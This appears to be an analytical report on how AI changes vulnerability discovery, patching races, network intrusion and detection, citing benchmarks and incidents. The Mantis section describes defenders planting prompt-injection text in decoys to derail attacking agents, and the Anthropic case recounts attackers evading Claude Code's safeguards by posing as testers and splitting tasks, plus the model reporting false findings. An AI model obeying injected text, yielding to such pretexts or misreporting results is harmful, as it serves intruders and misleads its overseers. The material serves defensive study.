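These rates come from a time when people found flaws slowly. At 25 fixes a month, the 423 that Mozilla made in April 2026 would have taken about 17 months. If the older rates apply to Firefox, and each new fix is as likely as an old one to remove a flaw that an attacker holds, April's fixes removed about 8% of an attacker's collection by the RAND estimate, or 20% to 27% by the other. This calculation is rough, but it shows how more searching can weaken Rescorla's argument even if many flaws remain.

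AI tools may also increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find, but this isn't certain. In *CyberGym-E2E*, only about a third of GPT-5.4's successful patches also stopped the crash that the researchers already knew about. Most of the others probably fixed a different flaw in the same program. The researchers had chosen old versions with known flaws, so current versions may contain fewer flaws.

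The overlap between two searches can also give an estimate of how many flaws remain. If one search finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is:

total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the searches find 200 and 100 flaws, with 50 in common. The first search found half of the flaws that the second found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 400. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Models that share blind spots would find too many of the same flaws, making the estimate too low. The Firefox announcements don't support such an estimate, because OpenAI counted only flaws that nobody had disclosed before.

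Later results make it unlikely that Mozilla had nearly finished in April. GPT-6 Cyber found the 81 flaws after that, and TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports 167 security fixes in a single October release. TecStudio credits all 167 to OpenAI's tools, but OpenAI counts 81. The total is still far above the monthly numbers of 2025. Google's Chrome had a record 429 fixes in June, according to 何.

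The curl result suggests, by contrast, that current tools may be running out of flaws they can find in that program. Its code is much smaller than Firefox's, at about 240,000 lines, and its maintainers had already searched it heavily. A better model could still find other flaws, as GPT-6 Cyber did in Firefox, so when a search stops finding flaws, the program may still contain some that the tool can't detect.

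Industry-wide counts are even harder to interpret. In *AI Vulnerability Finding* (November 2026), Schneier endorsed a social media comment that discoveries were on pace to add about 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, or 26% of all those previously recorded. The comment gave no source. Even if the number is right, a rising count could mean that defenders are clearing old flaws faster, that programmers are adding new ones faster, or both.

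### New flaws in new code

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out new flaws, but a short calculation can include them. Suppose that each month programmers add b flaws, and defenders find and fix a share f of all the flaws present. The number of flaws settles at b/f, where additions and repairs balance. If programmers add 20 flaws a month and defenders remove 5% of the total, the program ends up with 400 flaws. If better tools raise the share to 50%, it ends up with 40. But if AI also helps programmers write ten times as much code each month, with the same density of flaws, the total returns to 400.

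This makes AI-written code the main reason to doubt Mozilla's optimism. Mozilla warns that as AI does more of the programming, code may become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws may become more complex at least as fast as tools for finding them improve. How much code a team accepts and how carefully it checks that code may therefore matter as much as how well it searches for old flaws.

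Checking each code change when it is submitted is the most promising response. An agent has much less to search in a small change than in a whole program, and the AI Cyber Challenge gave some evidence that this helps. Of the 22 planted flaws that the competing systems found and fuzzers missed, 15 were in tasks that pointed to a recent change. Mozilla plans to scan each change when a programmer submits it. Like fuzzing before release, this would give developers a head start on outsiders in finding flaws.

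Smaller projects may not have anyone to run the scans or fix the flaws they find. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cost of human labor used to give such software some protection, because attackers could not afford to study every obscure program. An agent that succeeds against only 0.5% of 10,000 neglected systems would still break into 50 of them. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need agents that are equally good at finding and exploiting flaws, so they can predict which flaws attackers will use. Such agents would help a team like Mozilla's decide what to fix first, but would do little for a program that nobody maintains.

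## The time between a patch and its exploitation

Even when developers fix a flaw promptly, users remain exposed until they install the fix. In February 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust. An AI agent called Hacktron AI had discovered the flaw on its own. It let outsiders run commands without logging in (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

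### From discovery to installation

Usually, someone discovers a vulnerability and reports it privately, the developer writes and releases a patch, and the patch is installed on users' machines. Attackers sometimes exploit the flaw, and they can begin at any time after its discovery. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others.

AI has greatly sped up the discovery of software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it to the developer in private, so that a fix can be ready before attackers learn about it. AI can write such a report in minutes, but a person usually has to decide whether the flaw is real. *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, blames the resulting backlog for the closure of two programs that paid for reports, one of them curl's. AI can also draft the patch, but Zhang and colleagues found that a patch can pass every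 automatic check and still be wrong. The developer then releases the patch, usually with a notice that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions.

Installing a patch depends most on people and old equipment. An organization has to know which of its machines run the software, and deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, writes that some still keep track with spreadsheets and overlook whole systems. Someone has to test the patch and wait for a maintenance window, when the machine's owner allows interruptions. Medical devices and industrial controls may need the manufacturer's help, and some can't feasibly be patched. An AI agent can match patches to machines and run tests, but a person still has to approve stopping production at a factory.

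Attackers, unlike defenders, don't need permission to interrupt work. They may also find an exploit very useful even if it fails on half its targets, whereas a patch that broke half the machines would be unacceptable.

### What a patch gives away

A patch shows anyone who reads it where the flaw was. Suppose the old version of a program copies a user's name into a space meant for 64 characters, and the new version first checks the name's length. Someone who compares the two versions can see that long names caused the problem and which part of the program handled them. If the patch changes 50 lines of a million-line program, the comparison cuts the code to study by a factor of 20,000. Comparison also works when the source code is secret, because anyone with both versions can compare their machine instructions, although these are harder to read.

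After comparing the patched and unpatched code, an attacker still has to work out how to reach the flaw and what they could gain by exploiting it. AI models can help with this work, and they make it practical to examine every patch instead of a few promising ones. A developer can hide a security fix among other changes and say little about it. This slows the comparison without preventing it, and it gives users less reason to install the update quickly.

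Defenders study patches too, to check that a fix is complete and to learn what an attack would look like. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes a case in which both sides appear to have used AI. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut print-management servers as zero-days. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a campaign hit hundreds of organizations with exploits that were probably built using language models.

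### What Google found in 2026

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, found that AI was measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation, and the types of flaw people find. According to Greig, developers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of the year's new vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. CISA counted more than 67,000 new vulnerabilities by September, so attackers are known to have exploited only about 0.2% of them.

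Mascellino gives monthly averages that separate zero-days from n-days. Here, a vulnerability is a zero-day if the first known attack came before the patch and an n-day if it came after. The n-day figures in this table are the differences between the other two rows.

| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 |

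N-days nearly tripled and account for 60% of the increase. Much of the rise in zero-days came in August, when there were 22, compared with an average of about 9 a month over the previous seven months. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to use AI to analyze patches and public notices than to search for new flaws. That would explain the pattern, but the counts don't show how often attackers used AI to build the exploits.

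Half of the flaws that AI probably discovered allowed remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on a machine from elsewhere, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 58% of the AI group medium risk and 39% low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of other flaws. About 3% of each group was rated higher, so a larger share of the AI group was medium risk, but not a larger share was in the most dangerous categories. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers, who tend to point AI agents at critical systems instead of scanning widely, so the study doesn't show that AI is inherently better at finding serious flaws. Public records also undercount AI's discoveries. Google treats attacks on AI-discovered flaws, such as the one at BeyondTrust, as an early indicator and not yet a trend.

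In November, the same group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Riley reports that it describes the first known case of attackers using an AI framework to turn patches into exploits without human involvement. In the previous edition, two months earlier, the group reported that it had not yet observed fully autonomous attacks on real targets. Investigators found the framework on an exposed server that also held data stolen from victims.

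Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organizations the attackers had broken into with the framework. The server also held other attack tools, so the stolen data doesn't show what the framework itself achieved. The discovery is strong evidence that attackers are trying to automate this work, but we can infer little from it about how often they succeed. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that attackers were still mostly going after "known, unfixed issues", but faster and at greater scale. If so, installing patches promptly still protects against most of these attacks.

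### Why the published times conflict

News reports put the time defenders have at weeks, hours or even less than zero. The figures come from different samples and measure the time between different events.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) presents the annual findings of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Verizon (2026) summarized its annual breach report in a press release, and CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* quotes the report's figures on patching, which cover more than 13,000 organizations. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyzes in more detail the patching records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Rapid7, another security company, published its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*. Several of these sources rely on CISA's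 catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, a public list of flaws that attackers have used.

| Published figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| −7 days | Average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation | Kutscher |
| "Mere hours" | The time that defenders have, with no measurement given | Verizon |
| 5 days | Median time until a flaw enters CISA's catalog | Rapid7 |
| 28.5 days | Average time until a flaw enters CISA's catalog | Rapid7 |
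| 9 days | Median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to fixing it there | Abbasi |
| 43 days | Median time to patch a vulnerability fully | CyberScoop |

Mandiant's average can be negative because it includes zero-days. A flaw exploited ten days before its patch comes out counts as −10. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's sample for 2023 were zero-days. Google's monthly counts suggest the share was about three quarters in 2025.

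Suppose that 76 of 100 exploited flaws are zero-days that attackers first use 14 days before the patch, on average, and that attackers first use the other 24 flaws 15 days after it. The overall average is then:

(76 × −14 + 24 × 15) / 100 ≈ −7 days

These times are invented, but they show that the average can be −7 days even when users have two weeks to install a typical n-day patch. If only half of the flaws were zero-days and nothing else changed, the average would be +0.5 days. So a rise in the share of zero-days can sharply lower the average even if nobody turns patches into exploits any faster.

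The trend also began before AI could have had much to do with it. Mandiant's average was 63 days in 2018, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and 5 days in 2023. It was −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Faster exploitation of n-days and the high share of zero-days both contributed to the decline up to 2023. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

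Different definitions can also change the apparent number of early attacks. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) cites Verizon's finding that attackers used 29% of the flaws in CISA's catalog in 2025 before their public disclosure. Verizon's figure is far below Google's share of zero-days, but it comes from a different list and counts from disclosure instead of the patch.

Rapid7 measures the time until CISA adds a flaw to its catalog. CISA does this only after someone has seen an attack, so exploitation may begin well before that date. A few flaws that take months to reach the catalog pull the average far above the median. The median fell from 8.5 days and the average from 61. Verizon's press release says that AI is cutting the time for defense "from months to mere hours" but gives no data. The PaperCut case shows that a working exploit can appear within a day, but one case doesn't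 establish a typical time.

The figures of 9 and 43 days measure how long defenders take to fix flaws. Verizon's median rose to 43 days from 32 a year earlier. Organizations fully patched only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog, down from 38%, though the typical organization also had more of them to patch, 16 instead of 11. Abbasi found that defenders were doing more work than ever. Qualys counted each flaw once for every machine that had it, and the total rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The median time to fix a flaw on one machine stayed at 9 days, but that median can include only completed fixes. A large increase in AI-discovered flaws could therefore leave users exposed for longer even if attackers didn't use AI.

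### How many machines are still exposed on day five

Attackers started using the BeyondTrust flaw within four days, so it is useful to estimate how many machines would still lack a patch on day 5. Assume steady patching, in which every unpatched machine has the same chance of getting the patch each day. If half of the machines have it after h days, the share still exposed after t days is:

exposed share = 2^(−t/h)

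If half of the machines get the patch within 43 days (h = 43), the share still unpatched on day 5 is 2^(−5/43), or about 92%. To cut that share to 10%, half of the machines would need the patch within 1.5 days, which is nearly 30 times as fast.

But Verizon's 43 days is the median time to patch a vulnerability fully, not the time to fix half of all machines. An organization with one forgotten server may count as unfinished even if it has fixed everything else. In Qualys's records, which fit the formula better, 35% of affected machines still had the flaw 28 days after CISA listed it. Steady patching at that rate fixes half of the machines in about 18 days and leaves 83% exposed on day 5. That is slightly better than the first estimate, but patching would still have to be about 12 times as fast to bring exposure that day down to 10%.

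Patching rates vary in practice because some machines are much harder to fix than others. Abbasi reports a "long tail" of 9% of machines with no prospect of a fix soon. If those machines never get the patch, reducing the unpatched share to 10% by day 5 means that only another 1% of machines can remain unpatched. Half of the fixable machines would then need the patch within about 18 hours. Once patching is fast, almost all of the remaining exposure comes from the few machines that can't be patched.

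These estimates are still rough. Qualys measures from when CISA lists a flaw, not when the patch comes out, and organizations install some patches more urgently than others. They can also concentrate on the small share of flaws that attackers are likely to use. According to jcmunera, Verizon found that the chance of renewed attacks on a flaw falls by about half after 30 days and by half again after 90, so recent exploitation is a good guide to what to patch first. But organizations that wait for confirmed attacks are exposed to the first ones. Some try to predict which flaws will be exploited, and in 2025 defenders fixed 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaw. That was 30% more than the year before, but such early fixes fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of the total.

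### The cost of hurrying

Patching faster leaves less time to discover that a patch breaks something. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, but this doesn't show that hurried patching caused the others.

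An organization can sometimes reduce the danger before it installs a patch. DeSouza recommends approving emergency measures in advance, such as disconnecting a vulnerable system from the public internet while engineers test the patch. For the most critical work, deSouza also suggests a backup system built on different technology, so that an attack or a bad patch doesn't stop everything. Both measures add expense or inconvenience, but they let an organization respond within hours without relying on an untested patch.

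### Remedies that avoid the race

Automatic updates remove most of the delay between release and installation, because the machine installs the patch without waiting for approval. DeSouza recommends them wherever possible for systems that outsiders can reach over the internet. The developer can limit the damage from a faulty patch by sending it to a small group first. If a patch crashes one machine in a thousand, a trial on 10,000 machines will produce about ten crashes, which is usually enough to notice. The trial can take hours instead of weeks, though it may miss a fault that affects only unusual equipment.

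Automatic updates can also spread malicious code. If attackers take over a developer's release system, the customers who update immediately are the first to get the attackers' version. DeSouza notes that teams using shared code libraries have to choose between the newest version and an older one they trust.

Updates can't stop the first attacks on a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists. By Google's count, about 60% of the flaws exploited in 2026 were first exploited as zero-days. A later patch still protects the people attackers would have reached next, who can far outnumber the first victims. But it doesn't remove an attacker who has already broken in. In September, after attackers had exploited flaws in Citrix's NetScaler products, Mandiant's Charles Carmakal advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before patching.

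Memory-safe languages guard against memory errors as a class, including ones that nobody has found. Older languages such as C leave it to the programmer to avoid these errors. Memory-safe languages such as Rust have rules and automatic checks, so most such mistakes either prevent the program from being built or make it stop safely. A better tool for finding memory errors doesn't help an attacker if the code has none. Four of the five most common weaknesses in CISA's catalog, as Verizon lists them, involve the misuse of memory, including the use of memory after the program has released it.

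A memory-safe language does not prevent the fifth weakness on Verizon's list, which lets outsiders control a file's name or location. It also would not necessarily have prevented the BeyondTrust flaw, in which the software treated an outsider's text as a command. Rewriting old software is slow and can introduce new mistakes. Developers can get much of the benefit sooner by using a safe language for new code and for the parts that handle data from outsiders. AI can help translate old code, but someone has to check that the new version does the same job, which is as hard as checking an AI-written patch.

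Developers of verified code specify exactly what a program must and must not do, then prove mathematically that the code complies, as they did for seL4, a small operating system kernel. The proof covers every input, not just those that someone tested. Verification is a promising use of AI because a computer can check each step of a proof and reject a faulty one, no matter who or what wrote it. But a proof covers only the properties its developers specified, and it holds only if the hardware behaves as expected. Correct behavior is also much easier to describe for a kernel or an encryption routine than for a web browser, so verification is likely to protect small, critical components long before it protects whole products.

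None of these remedies will soon protect old equipment that nobody can update, such as a hospital scanner or factory controller. For these machines, deSouza recommends compensating controls, which are protections outside the machine. A hospital can put the scanner on a separate part of its network and block every connection the scanner doesn't need. The flaw remains, but an attacker has to get through the rest of the network to reach it.

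## Breaking into networks and detecting intruders

Putting a hospital scanner on a separate part of the network helps because exploiting a flaw is usually only the start of an attack, giving the attacker access to one program or machine. To steal research data or shut down a factory, the attacker typically has to complete a chain of steps, which together make up an intrusion: get onto a first machine, learn what else is on the network, steal passwords or login tokens, use them to reach other machines, gain administrator rights, and copy or damage something valuable.

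An attacker may need only one way into a network, but the chain of steps that follows gives defenders more chances to stop the intrusion. Most steps leave traces in the logs that computers keep of their activity, and a defender may need to notice only one step. The defender can also mislead the intruder with decoys, such as a fake server that no employee has a reason to use, or cut off access by canceling a stolen password or disconnecting a machine.

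If an attacker completes each step with probability p, and any failure ends the attack, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. With 32 steps, an attacker who succeeds at 95% of them finishes 19% of attacks, and one who succeeds at 99% finishes 72%. The same arithmetic can help the defender, who has an 81% chance of noticing at least one of the 32 steps even if each has only a 5% chance of being noticed. Real steps are not independent, and an attacker can often retry one that fails, but small changes in skill on either side can have large effects.

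### From partial attacks to complete ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, to test whether AI models can carry out an attack from start to finish. Many older tests are capture-the-flag challenges, which test one skill at a time by having a model exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text, called a flag. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level challenges. No model could solve any challenges at that level before April 2025.

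The Institute's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the Institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these two ranges. Each doubling of the computing power used for an attack added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of leveling off.

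Models began to finish the attacks in April 2026, when an early version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the ranges. The Decoder reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* adds that it was the first to finish Cooling Tower. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results on a harder range.

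| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 (22 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
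| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The designers of The Last Ones left a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, so the models had to find their own. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the Institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time. Both Astra models beat it the first time the Institute used it. They formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the Institute had not seen models do in its ranges before.

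The median cost of a successful attack was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which makes a true success rate below about 78% unlikely but doesn't prove that it always succeeds.

### The conditions behind the $168

The Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results may overstate what a member of the public could get the models to do. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the Institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started as intruders with a foothold in the network. The next version of the range will test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start inside it.

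Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network or responding, so an attacker could make detectable mistakes and try again without losing access. As the calculation with 32 steps shows, even a small chance of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker had fewer ways in but less to search. According to Thesis9, the Institute regards the results as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities, because solving one range doesn't show the upper limit of what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

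Other tests suggest that the improvement extends beyond one range. Irregular, a security testing company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This was the largest improvement among the company's three sets of tests.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2026) compared seven AI agents with ten professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, outperformed nine of the ten professionals. In a penetration test, testers look for weaknesses with the owner's permission, so the result is better evidence of how well agents find ways in than of how well they stay hidden from defenders trying to remove them.

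### When agents attack and defend at once

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 contests, each between two teams of AI agents with identical vulnerable machines. On each team, one agent defended the team's machine while another tried to break into the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. Each contest lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if the services on their machine stopped working.

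| Outcome | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders appear to do much better than attackers if patching one flaw counts as success, but the advantage disappears if they also have to keep services running. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and broke something. In eight of the 11 contests with a winner, neither team captured a flag, and the points for keeping services running decided the result.

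Balassone and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that AI favors attackers. They found no statistically significant difference between the rates of breaking in and of patching without disruption, but with only 46 teams, a large difference could have gone undetected. Their 95% confidence interval runs from a 14-point advantage for defenders to a 22-point advantage for attackers. The setup also favored defenders in some ways, since they had full control of their machines while attackers had only an address, and 15 minutes was often too short for a complete attack. People sometimes had to redirect the agents on both sides.

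Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran the same attacks on larger networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders made the machines' settings more secure, watched for intruders and responded to them. On two test networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the most effective arrangement of defenders cut the share of flags the attacker captured from 100% to zero. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when a defender was present.

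Defenders did less well on a simulated company network. Without a defender, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines. A defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 cut that number by 45%, to about six, and made the attack take three times as long. A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus did, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out of the system. Despite the early detection, the attacker again took over 11 machines.

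The smaller model captured no flags as an attacker on the test networks where it matched Opus as a defender. A defender who controls the machines and can change them in advance may therefore not need a model as capable as the attacker's, at least on a simple network. The results from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues show that a model can be much better at one role than the other. This gives reason to doubt their expectation that improvements in AI will help both sides equally because both use the same models.

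Several members of both research teams work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used in the experiments, so the company has an interest in showing that AI defenders work. Defenders in a test also know that an attack is coming, while a company's security staff have to find an attacker among employees who are mostly doing ordinary work.

### Finding an intruder in the logs

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested only the search for malicious events in logs. AI agents received raw logs from Windows computers, recorded during 106 real attack procedures, and had to identify exactly when each malicious event happened. The researchers grouped the attacks by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at that stage, such as stealing passwords.

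A model passed if it found more than half of the evidence for every tactic. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that 11 models were tested in more than 880 runs and none passed. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence per tactic and 63% on its strongest tactic, according to Security Today (2026). It found three times as many malicious events as Gemini 3 Flash but cost 100 times as much, MSSP Alert reports, or about 33 times as much per event.

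A model that misses more than half of the evidence can still catch most intruders if its misses are independent. If it has a 46% chance of noticing each step, an attacker has about a 5% chance (0.54⁵) of getting through five steps unnoticed. But every model in the test missed entire categories of attack, so an attacker who used only those methods might go unnoticed.

Detecting more of an intruder's steps also does little good if those detections are lost among false alarms. Suppose a company records 10 million events a day and a detector wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000. Someone has to investigate 100 false alarms every day, perhaps to find one intruder a year. A detector sensitive enough to notice faint traces may raise too many false alarms to be useful.

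The benchmark's developers work for Simbian, which sells AI agents for security operations and threat hunting, the search for intruders already inside a network. The company has a commercial interest in showing that general models fail on their own. SecurityBrief US quotes Simbian's claim of 95% accuracy when the company adds its own tools, but that figure comes from customers' systems, so comparing it with the benchmark's 46% doesn't show how much the tools help. The 46% result also predates the GPT-6 models, so it is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

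Kumar, Simbian's chief executive, argues that defense is harder because an attacker has a clear target while a defender sees only partial traces of the attacker. Defense is easier when defenders search their own systems for weaknesses, as an attacker would. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several leading models to search a test copy of its own research platform for insecure settings. The teams found and fixed several real problems, including one that could have let an attacker impersonate other users.

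### Prompt injection as a trap

Defenders can also exploit weaknesses in the attacker's AI agent. An agent that breaks into a network has to read what the network's machines send back, and it can mistake text in those replies for instructions. Defenders can therefore use prompt injection, usually a threat to people who use AI agents, against the attacker.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a defense built on this principle. Mantis sets up decoy services that look easy to break into. When an agent attacks one, the decoy replies with planted text intended for the agent's language model. The text can draw the agent into a long, pointless search that wastes the attacker's time and money, or lead it to do something that gives the defender access to the attacker's machine. In the paper's experiments, Mantis disrupted the automated attacks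 more than 95% of the time.

A decoy has few harmless visitors, so Mantis avoids many of the false alarms that make log analysis difficult. Defenders also don't need to know which flaw the attacker plans to use. But the planted text affects only attackers who let a language model read it, and a person supervising the attacking agent may notice that it has strayed from its task.

The experiments used agents from 2024 that nobody had adapted to resist Mantis. Newer agents may ignore planted text more often, and an attacker who knows about the method can filter the replies or teach the agent to recognize decoys. Nasr and colleagues found that prompt injections could get past nearly every published protection, which gives defenders some encouragement. But their attackers could revise an injection many times after seeing how the target responded. A defender usually can't see the intruder's agent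 and may get only one attempt.

Breaking into the attacker's machine in return is also legally risky, and the machine may belong to an earlier victim, so wasting the agent's time is safer. The same weakness can hurt defenders, since an intruder may be able to place text in logs that the defender's AI agent will read. An agent that can disconnect machines or cancel passwords would be a particularly attractive target.

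### Intrusions outside the laboratory

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions. The attackers got around the model's safeguards by posing as security testers and dividing the operation into tasks that looked routine.

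The model sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results. The group relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools, which suggests that AI gave it speed and scale more than new methods.

Anthropic's report is good evidence that spies were already using AI agents for most stages of an intrusion in 2025, but weaker evidence of how much the agents helped. Anthropic was describing misuse of its own product and published too few technical details for outsiders to check its account. The 80% to 90% figure measures how much of the work the agents did, not how difficult it was, and the few decisions left to people may have been the ones that mattered most. We also don't know how many of the 30 organizations the same group could have broken into without AI.

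Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers used a model that Anthropic ran. It could not have monitored an open model running on the attackers' own machines.

Later cases suggest that AI-assisted intrusions have become more common. *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin* (Saxton, 2026) describes a September 2026 Anthropic report on another espionage group, which Anthropic linked to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. Between March and August, the espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, including government ministries, embassies and suppliers of military drone technology. The report also covers Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates.

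As of September 22, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed lower costs for attackers largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some of the rise could reflect investigators getting better at recognizing AI, and the NCSC gave no count.

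### Who gains from AI in a network conflict

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in 2025 that advances in AI could shift the advantage to attackers. Skilled people have always been scarce, which limits how many intrusions a group can run at once, and AI agents could remove that limit. The range results support this concern. At $168 each, 1,000 attacks like those on Zero Energy would cost $168,000, although real networks would differ and the attacker would first need a foothold in each. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also reports that one model used progress a different model had made in an earlier attack, which saved time and money. If a defender doesn't fully clean up after one intruder, the next intrusion may therefore cost less.

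But nobody was trying to stop the attacks in the ranges. An article in the journal *International Security*, summarized in Lawfare, argues that AI will help defenders more than attackers because intruders have to use other people's systems without being noticed, which depends on deception. According to the article, AI is good at recognizing patterns, which helps with detection, but less good at the creative work of deceiving people.

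Part of this argument looks weaker after December 2026. The Astra models did original research to find routes that the range's designers had not planned, so a lack of creativity probably won't hold attackers back for long. However, the Institute did not test whether the models could hide. Simbian's results show that general models were not yet reliable at detection in April. The best support for the article comes from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, where an active defender sharply reduced the attacker's success on every network tested, though not with every defending model. Mantis suggests that deception may also help defenders more than the article allows, since they control what an intruder sees.

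In a review of how advanced AI affects cybersecurity, Potter and colleagues (2025) expect attackers to benefit more in the near term, because defenders need more reliable tools and take longer to put fixes in place. The 23 contests support the claim about reliability, although Balassone and colleagues drew a more optimistic conclusion from them. More than half of the teams that patched a flaw failed to keep everything running, and alias2-mini's lockout was the same kind of failure. The contests could not test the claim about delay, because agents could install patches immediately, without approval.

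Saxton contrasts an attacker who went from a stolen login token to full administrator control in three hours with government security teams that need weeks to get a new detection rule approved and running. Dave Chismon of the NCSC likewise argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A better model won't help defenders much if their organization doesn't let it act, but a model that can act might cut off a hospital ward or a payroll system by mistake.

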